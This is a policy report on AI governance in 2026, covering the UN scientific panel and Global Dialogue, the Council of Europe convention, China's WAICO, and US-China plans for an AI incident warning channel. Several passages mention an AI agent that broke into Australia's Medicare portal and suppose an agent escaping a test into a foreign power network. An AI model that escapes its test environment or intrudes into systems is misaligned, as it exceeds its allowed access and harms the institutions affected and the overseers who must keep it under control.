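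Guterres chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Under the rules described in Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The membership must balance gender and region, and the members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

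The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists researchers from countries including Ethiopia, Cabo Verde, Uganda and Burkina Faso. The United States and China have two members each, according to The Republic (2026). Both Americans are academics: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, who has retired from the University of Colorado. Countries that build frontier models therefore have little more weight on the panel than countries that don't.

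The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 for a term that runs until 11 February 2029. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine's representative objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. According to the UN's summary, the British representative urged the members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. That was sensible advice, because the panel has no powers and can influence governments only if they believe it.

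The panel published its *Preliminary Report* less than five months later, on 1 July. UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026) lists seven subjects the report covers, including the direction of AI science, its uses in health and farming, and its economic effects. The UN's announcement highlighted a warning that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. IPS (2026), a news agency, reported the panel's view that countries without scientific evidence to guide their policies will fall further behind. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

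The brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face is a better test of the panel's usefulness. It came out two months after OpenAI accepted responsibility, which is fast for the UN, and two days before the Security Council met on the same subject. Scientists can write that quickly when 193 delegations don't have to agree on each sentence. But the United States, which has the most frontier developers, now supports neither of the two main international assessments. It voted against the panel and, in the same month, declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report*.

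### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue began in September 2025 and held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after months of consultations on several continents. Its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They argued that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). A recurring theme was protecting children from AI-related harm, which governments can agree on even when they disagree about frontier models.

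A co-chairs' summary is two diplomats' account of a discussion. Governments don't negotiate the wording, so it can be published quickly, but any of them can say that it misrepresents the discussion. By November, delegations were already arguing about how to quote this summary.

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. Such understandings would go further than a summary but create no obligations. Two days of UN meetings usually provide about twelve hours, which would not be enough for each of the 193 members to speak for four minutes. Most of the work will therefore have to happen beforehand, and the Center on International Cooperation expects what happens in the months between sessions to determine whether wide participation leads to any shared position.

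### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Security Council has only 15 members and, unlike the panel and the Dialogue, can make decisions that bind every UN member without ratification. In 2004 it ordered all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. It could in theory do the same for dangerous AI models, but any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto a decision.

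France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a briefing for ministers on the 23rd, which its foreign minister chaired. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject was a matter of international peace and security because AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that can serve peaceful or harmful ends.

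The cyber part of that argument soon had more support. EconoTimes reported in late November that Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, had told the Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. The Council takes weeks to negotiate a resolution, so it could not respond to a single attack at that speed, but it could agree in advance on who must warn whom.

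At the September meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against letting talks between governments "drift toward global governance". The Chinese ambassador took the opposite side. China wants the UN at the centre of AI rules. Mills describes an October policy document, the Xiong'an Vision, in which China repeated this position and favoured more open-source cooperation with developing countries. In February, China's representative had urged the scientific panel to treat building up poorer countries' abilities as a "core issue".

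China gives up little by taking this position. Spreading open models and training foreign specialists would not limit what Chinese companies can build, and China could veto any binding Council decision that imposed such limits. China has also proposed a separate AI organisation.

### The American case against global rules

The United States objects mainly to where such talks may lead. When it voted against an Assembly resolution on military AI in 2025, its delegation warned of a regime that would impose "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This fear has some basis, since diplomats often agree on a framework first and add obligations later, as they did for the ozone layer. Less than five months after the panel's first report, Guterres asked for a framework on AI risks within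 a year.

A global limit would also burden states unevenly. Most frontier developers are American, so the United States would give up the most, while most governments voting for the limit would give up nothing. The American representative said in February that these technologies "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". If so, a limit that nobody can verify is dangerous. A country with a free press and publicly traded companies would find it hard to cheat, but a more secretive rival could sign and carry on, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A universal body would also be slow to correct a rule that targeted the wrong harm.

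These are good arguments against a badly designed treaty, but they are weaker against the panel and the Dialogue, which can't write one. The representative urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technology, but neither body has the power to regulate. Talks also couldn't turn into legal obligations without American consent, because the United States could decline to ratify a treaty and has a veto in the Council. The talks could still affect American companies indirectly if other governments based conditions for selling in their markets on a shared UN text.

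National control also leaves other countries exposed. The agent behind Australia's Medicare breach belonged to an American company. American rules might have prevented the breach, but Australians have no say in them. The United States has accepted part of this argument by agreeing with China to share warnings about incidents. It appears to object less to international commitments than to making them in a forum where every state takes part.

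### The November vote

UN members were much more evenly divided in the Second Committee, which handles the General Assembly's economic and development questions. Russia introduced a draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

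The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military uses of AI. It demands respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* that the draft also affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion. It also supports technology transfer, linguistic diversity and "digital sovereignty", which usually means a state's control over its own data and digital systems.

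The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on the UN's press release. (The Russian outlets give 42 abstentions. With 47, the total comes to 183 states, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms, so the higher figure is probably right. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Kommersant published the result while it was still the 24th in New York.)

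The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The objection was probably about open-source software, as Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, acknowledged complaints that the text paid too much attention to it. The subject is commercially sensitive because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft broke with an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Other delegations accused Russia of opening parallel talks and quoting the co-chairs' summary selectively. Russia denied creating duplicate processes, and Chumakov said the negotiators had removed the most contentious passages.

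| Date | Decision | For–against–abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The Assembly's first resolution on AI, about safe and trustworthy systems | No vote | Led the text |
| August 2025 | Rules for the panel and the Dialogue | No vote | Did not ask for a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel | 117–2–2 | Against |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the panel and the Dialogue (committee only) | 79–57–47 | Against |

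Mills calls the November vote the deepest split on AI that the UN has recorded and suggests that the consensus of 2024 has broken. The vote count is better evidence for the first claim than for the second. The European Union, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland had all welcomed the panel in February, and the reasons they gave in November concerned the resolution's text and how Russia had produced it. Many European governments would also hesitate to support almost any Russian resolution while the war in Ukraine continues.

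Developing countries' support for the draft was less uniform than Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) suggests. The article, from a Russian state outlet, presents the result as a victory for countries that don't want a few states and corporations to dictate their digital future. But the Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so dozens of developing countries did not vote for the draft. Mexico voted for it but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

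The committee's approval is a recommendation. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, and its resolution would not be binding either.

### Why developing countries want a universal forum

The best-known evidence for their case comes from the advisory body's 2024 report. It looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, among them the OECD's principles and the Bletchley declaration, and found that 118 of the 193 UN members had taken part in none. Most of the 118 were developing countries. (Mills writes that only seven states had participated at all. Seven is the number that had joined every one of the initiatives, and 75 had joined at least one.)

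The figure is out of date, since more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. It also counts signatures, which are a poor guide to influence because a government can endorse a text it never helped to write. The excluded governments complain mainly about their lack of influence. At the November vote, Cuba's delegate said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI as well as in setting the rules.

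Fairness is one reason to give more governments a part in writing the rules. Another is that governments have less reason to enforce a rule they had no part in writing, and released models can run in any country with enough chips. A government that can't get AI on reasonable terms may see limits as a way for rich countries to keep their lead. Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty make a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. Offering technology and training could make limits easier to accept, but it would also spread some of the abilities the limits are supposed to control.

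Governments have equal membership but not equal means to use it. A small delegation may have one diplomat following AI along with several other subjects, while the United States can send specialists. Zambia abstained over this gap, which the Russian draft did not close.

### What universal membership costs

Universal membership slows the work. Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024 and received its first report 21 months later. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the Dialogue's openness gives it legitimacy but also makes it harder for members to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

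How much these drawbacks matter depends on what states want to agree on. Limits on training frontier models need the consent of very few governments, because the United States and China have authority over nearly all the developers. Adding 190 states to the negotiation would create many chances for delay and add little control. Incident warnings benefit from wide membership, because an agent can break into a computer anywhere, and a country outside the system may not know whom to call. Scientific evidence does too, because another government can read a report without slowing down the people who write it.

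Even a narrow deal on training would eventually need more members, because a developer could otherwise move its work to a country that had not joined. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before nearly every other state joined. A similar order could work for AI, with the main powers settling the limits first and the UN then bringing in everyone else. The other states might refuse terms they had no part in writing, which is a reason to keep them informed from the start.

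The May session falls about six months before the deadline Guterres has proposed for a framework. Paying for delegates from the poorest countries to prepare and attend would answer Zambia's objection without requiring the United States and China to agree on anything, and it would cost very little compared with governments' other proposals.

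## The Council of Europe convention and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

None of the UN's texts on AI obliges a government to change its laws, but two agreements made outside the UN are treaties. The Council of Europe's framework convention sets rules for how governments and companies treat people when they use AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, would help its members adopt AI. By late 2026, the convention had one of the five ratifications it needed to take effect, and China was still preparing to open WAICO.

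### What the convention requires

The convention mainly protects people from AI that others use on them. Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit. According to the Council of Europe, the state must make sure that the city documents how it uses the system and gives applicants enough information to challenge both a refusal and the use of the system itself. Applicants must be able to complain to an authority with the power to act, and anyone who deals with a chatbot must be told that it is not a person. Someone must also repeatedly assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to reduce those risks.

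The convention's duties on democracy and the rule of law are broader. States must prevent AI from undermining the independence of courts, the separation of powers or people's ability to take part in public debate and form their own opinions, but each government chooses how to do so. Each state should also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, though the convention itself doesn't ban any.

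### How companies got a separate rule

The Council of Europe's draft convention, published in early 2023, covered AI systems built and used by either public bodies or private companies. The United States pressed for a treaty that would bind public authorities and let each state decide whether to include companies. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, resisted. The news site Euractiv reported this dispute at the time. It also reported that campaign groups had been excluded from the drafting sessions at the Americans' request. They could still attend the plenary meetings, which is probably why the Council of Europe describes 68 outside representatives as actively involved.

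Under the final compromise, a state must deal with the risks from private companies but can choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and duties to the companies directly, or take "other measures" that serve the same purpose. Norway chose direct application when it signed, so a Norwegian bank that uses AI to refuse loans would have much the same duties as the city in the example. Ukraine chose other measures, which could be separate laws or guidance.

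The EU will apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act. EU ratification therefore adds few or no new obligations for developers that sell in Europe.

### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover national defence. This was never really open to negotiation, because the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes defence from the organization's work. The exemptions for national security and research took shape later in the drafting. A state doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development is also exempt, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

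Together, these exemptions leave out most of what makes frontier AI a problem between states. A model still in training counts as research, intelligence agencies can invoke national security, and armies are exempt outright. The convention applies mainly to what people do with a model once it is in civilian use, and it sets no limit on the model's capabilities.

A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will monitor compliance. States must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. It can make findings and recommendations, but it has no inspectors and can't impose fines.

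The European Court of Human Rights may give the convention more force than the conference does. Its judgments bind all 46 Council of Europe members, and it has often used the organisation's other treaties to interpret the rights it protects. A person harmed by a government's AI system could cite the convention before the court. The court has no authority over the United States, Canada or Japan.

### One ratification out of five

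The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026: the EU, 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The Council of Europe's page lists 20 because it leaves out Albania, which signed in June. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026, more than 20 months after it opened for signature. Claims online that the treaty has been in force since November 2025 are wrong.

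The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. Its 27 member states have not signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from non-EU signatories such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more states, including three Council of Europe members, ratified this December, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

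The United States signed the treaty under the Biden administration, but ratification looks unlikely under a government that rejects global governance of AI. China took no part in the drafting, so it can join only after the treaty is in force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

### China's proposals before WAICO

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which is reproduced in the Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a submission to a UN commission. China called on countries to give development and security equal weight and to build open, fair and effective governance through dialogue. It supported testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control. It opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains, a fairly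 clear reference to American controls on chip exports.

In July 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*), and the Assembly adopted it without opposition.

A year later, on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November.

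The Xiong'an Vision of October 2026 likewise supports a central UN role and open-source cooperation with developing countries. A three-day forum in Xiong'an that month discussed AI oversight alongside trade, the deep sea, the polar regions and outer space. China appears to treat AI as part of a wider argument that developing countries should have more say in international rules. The 2023 initiative proposes no specific cap on training frontier models, and accounts of the Xiong'an document mention none.

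### Twenty-eight, 29 or 38 members

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Asia Times wrote that China had formed partnerships with 28 nations, the same group without China.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brought the number of signatories to 37. By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

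The treaty's first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists Algeria and South Africa among the African signatories. Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan also signed. No African country helped draft the Council of Europe convention. Georgia has signed both agreements.

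On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the WAICO agreement, less than four months after the signing. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first founding member to approve it. Russia's government followed with a decree, which Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, reported on 18 November. The decree instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests China keeps the official record of who has joined.

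### What WAICO is for

The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. A Chinese state television report, summarised by the business outlet Yicai in July, lists three priorities. The first is building AI skills in developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO is also meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, encourage shared open-source development, and support the UN's role in governing AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards to these aims.

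Chinese official accounts are much less informative about how WAICO will run. The Standing Committee's decision, as Beijing Daily published it, is a single sentence. The television report mentions that the agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision-making and membership, but it doesn't name the organs or explain how members will vote. The published accounts also don't specify who will pay or how many states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

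These details will largely determine how much control China has over WAICO. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2016, votes depend mostly on how much capital a member provides. China holds about 26 percent of them, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. If WAICO gives each member one vote but China pays most of the budget, China would still strongly influence what the organisation does.

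### Access for poorer countries

Developing countries have a practical reason to join China's organization. Mills cites an estimate by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, that researchers and developers in all 54 African countries together have access to fewer than 1,000 of the graphics processors that run AI. A large American data centre can hold more than a hundred times as many. Governments that can barely use AI get limited help from European rules on using it fairly.

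António Guterres attended the signing and gave the project some support. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said in Shanghai the next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He called WAICO a natural development of China's 2023 initiative. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South (developing countries).

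China can offer training and good open-weight models, which members could adapt to their own languages. It would have more trouble supplying processors, because American export controls have left its own companies short of the best ones. None of the official accounts includes a commitment to give members a specific amount of money or compute.

### Influence for China

Sceptics expect China to gain the most. Mills argues that Beijing sees international AI bodies as places to advance its own model of governance. The Outlook Business article *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, written before the agreement existed, called the plan a test of whether China could turn its economic weight into lasting influence over the rules.

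This is most likely to happen through technical standards. If members write WAICO's standards into their purchasing rules, and Chinese products already meet those standards, Chinese suppliers start with an advantage. Each ministry that installs their systems then makes it more expensive for the next one to choose something else, as in Arthur's model of lock-in.

The organisation could bring China money as well as influence. Asia Times quotes Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, who expects the companies that install systems, connect data, retrain workers and "collect annual fees" to profit most from AI in industry, ahead of those that make the models. He was talking about Chinese factories, but an organisation that matches foreign governments with suppliers could help create the same business abroad.

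So far, members have not acted as a bloc. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in June (Kazakhstanskaya Pravda, *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership*, 2026) and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. In September, Kazakhstan and South Africa joined the Nordic-led Call for Control. These governments seem to be taking help and influence wherever they can get them. This is easy because, according to the television report, joining WAICO does not affect a member's cooperation with others.

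The two views of WAICO are compatible, since China has more reason to pay for other countries' access to AI if it gains influence in return. The organisation has not started work, so it is too early to tell how good the arrangement will be for the other members. A member that receives models it can run on its own machines, and staff who can maintain them, would be much less dependent than one that rents a finished service.

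### Neither treaty limits frontier models

| | Council of Europe convention | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 21 | 38 |
| Approvals reported | EU | China, Russia |
| United States | Signed, not ratified | Not a member |
| China | Has not signed | Founder and host |
| Main purpose | Protecting people affected by AI | Wider access to AI and shared standards |
| Checks on members | Reports to a conference of governments | None described in official accounts |
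| Limit on training frontier models | None | None reported |

According to the state television report, WAICO will not place "unnecessary" limits on its members' AI development. This leaves room for necessary limits, but none of the organisation's three priorities involves setting any. In 2025 a Chinese foreign ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, said its first task would be to draft technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business. Such guidelines are not legally binding, even when a body founded by treaty issues them.

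Chinese officials are considering security reviews for frontier models at home, so China doesn't object to every restriction. But WAICO would be an odd place to negotiate international limits, because its main purpose is to spread AI and most of its members have no frontier developer to restrain.

### What legal force adds

The Council of Europe convention binds its members to rules for their own conduct. Once a state ratifies it, those duties last through changes of government unless the state formally withdraws, and its courts may be able to apply them. The WAICO agreement mainly creates an organisation and gives it the legal power to hire staff, sign contracts and collect contributions. From what China has published, a state could join without changing any of its AI policies.

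The Medicare breach shows that legal force helps little when a treaty leaves out the relevant subject. Even if the United States had ratified the convention and it had been in force in June 2026, nothing in the text would have obliged OpenAI or the US government to warn Australia. Because the agent belonged to a private company, the United States could have relied on measures of its own choosing. The company could have argued that its work was exempt research. It is also doubtful that the breach met the convention's requirement of interference with human rights, because the stolen files held no individual's medical data. The Paris Call is not binding, but it does cover early warnings and the shutdown of models during training.

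The omissions may also have made the convention possible. The United States would almost certainly not have signed a text that covered its armed forces or regulated its companies directly. A framework convention can be a first step, as the ozone treaties showed, and governments could later add a protocol on frontier models. That protocol could not cover military use unless governments changed the Council of Europe's statute.

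A limit on frontier training would have to bind both the United States and China. The United States has signed the convention but not joined WAICO, and China has done the reverse.

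## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have found it easier to deal with each other directly than to join each other's organisations. Since 2024 they have agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue on AI risks and promised to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. None of these agreements is a treaty, and most consist of a few sentences in summaries that each government wrote separately.

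### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement or specific project, though both sides called it constructive. The two governments did not hold a second round.

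Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment required little of them, since neither is known to have planned otherwise, and nobody can verify it. It also doesn't cover AI that detects an apparent attack or advises the person deciding how to respond. Still, China had not made this commitment before, and it remains the clearest limit on AI that both governments have published.

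### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

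Anthropic's Mythos Preview probably helped bring about the talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first treated the model's abilities as American hype or a pretext for restricting access. They later worried that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. China therefore had its own reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication. Lee adds that China sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, too.

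The two governments assigned AI mainly to their trade negotiators. An analysis from Fudan University describes this as practical, because the trade teams already meet often. The arrangement also makes AI safety easier to bargain away for concessions on tariffs or chips. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution with both the ability to test models and authority over national security. In the United States, for instance, Bessent runs the Treasury, while the government's AI testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department.

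### The September texts

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry counted this as the first dialogue. Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese list from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

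| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology, so negotiators probably agreed on the wording. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text doesn't use that term, and neither did the foreign ministry when it welcomed further dialogue on 28 September, according to Xinhua.

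The difference is harmless as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. If a later official used the term in its usual sense, AI far beyond human ability, the channel would exclude the agent that broke into the Medicare portal and almost everything else that has happened so far.

The two governments had already interpreted "strategic stability", the phrase they use for their whole relationship, differently. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their accounts of the May summit. It finds that Washington took the phrase to mean making competition manageable enough to deliver economic and political benefits, while Beijing took it to also mean respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, which the White House summary did not mention.

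Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

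### The exchange due in November

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account run by Chinese state television, was unusually specific about what the November exchange would cover. It cited people involved in the negotiations, who said that time had been short in September, so the two countries planned to work on the details in November. The countries wanted to decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a severe loss of control, and to set rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if a government failed to report one.

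Bessent's agenda only partly overlapped with this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he expected the American side to bring up checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. In a speech reported on 11 November, he said the two countries were still setting up the channel (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

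It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date or said who would staff the channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, but a conversation between presidents could not settle the questions on the Chinese list. No agreed definition, deadline or contact point has become public.

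### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi spoke for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two held hands and hugged briefly, and that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which Xi had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

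Bessent reported the main result on AI, telling CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, cites no Chinese confirmation or written text, so the understanding is less certain than the Lima statement, which both governments published. Bessent's account is plausible because Xi had said in Washington that AI should always be under human control, but nobody can hold China to one American official's summary.

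Bessent also described its scope in different ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. If a commander ordered an offensive and released 500 drones that choose their own targets, this would satisfy the last version, because a person launched the operation, but it would break the first. A cyberattack that spreads by itself would raise the same difficulty.

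The narrowest version would require little change from either military, since commanders are unlikely to let software start a major operation. It would also not cover most of the weapons under discussion in Geneva, where the United States was opposing a mandate for treaty negotiations that same week.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up most of it, because the two countries have not completed a planned reduction of tariffs on $30 billion of goods and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. But publishing the Shenzhen understanding in matching texts would take very little negotiating time if they really agree on it.

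### What a working channel needs

A paper from Tsinghua University warns that rivals could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese electricity company, Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American servers. They wouldn't be able to tell whether it came from a faulty test or from US Cyber Command, and they might have only hours to decide whether to strike back.

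A warning could prevent that mistake, but only if the two governments have already agreed on several things, including what counts as an *incident*. A government may want to hear only about agents that go out of control, like the one in the example, or also about criminals who use a model to steal money. Another Tsinghua University paper suggests starting from the categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, which separate misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. Malfunctions are the obvious category to begin with, because a government can warn about one without admitting hostile intent.

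The two governments also need an alert threshold, since reporting every failed test would make the serious cases hard to spot. Leaving the decision to the sender would not work well. In a hypothetical case, giving a warning does the sender 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while being blamed for a deliberate attack does it 20. If there is a 10 percent chance that the other side will find the intrusion and blame the sender, the expected harm from silence is 2, so the sender should give the warning. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected harm is only 0.6, so the sender does better by staying silent. A self-interested government would therefore report intrusions that its rival was likely to discover anyway and hide the ones its rival most needed to hear about. A fixed rule, such as reporting any unauthorised entry into a power, health or military network, would remove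 some of that discretion.

The channel needs staff at both ends at all hours, including people who understand computer logs. The staff must have the authority to send a warning without waiting for several ministries to approve it, and to contact someone who can halt a military response. The receiving side must be required to reply, at least to confirm within an hour that a named official has received the message. Otherwise, the sender cannot tell whether its explanation has been read or ignored.

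A government must also learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. A hotline would not have helped Australia during the weeks when only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it defines those incidents narrowly, and 15 days is too long in a crisis. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that California could build trust with China first while Washington moves more slowly. California could share expertise, but it has no authority over the armed forces that might misread an attack.

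The hardest problem is getting the receiver to believe the message, since a government that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to blame a runaway model. The sender would have to provide evidence the receiver can check, such as the network addresses the agent used and a record of its commands, which Chinese defenders could compare with their own logs. The sender could also shut the agent down at a time announced in advance. The records might reveal how the company tests its models, so the two sides would do well to agree beforehand on the minimum to hand over.

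### What older hotlines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode an important message from Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line. It carried text by teleprinter, which gave translators time to work and avoided misheard remarks. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour.

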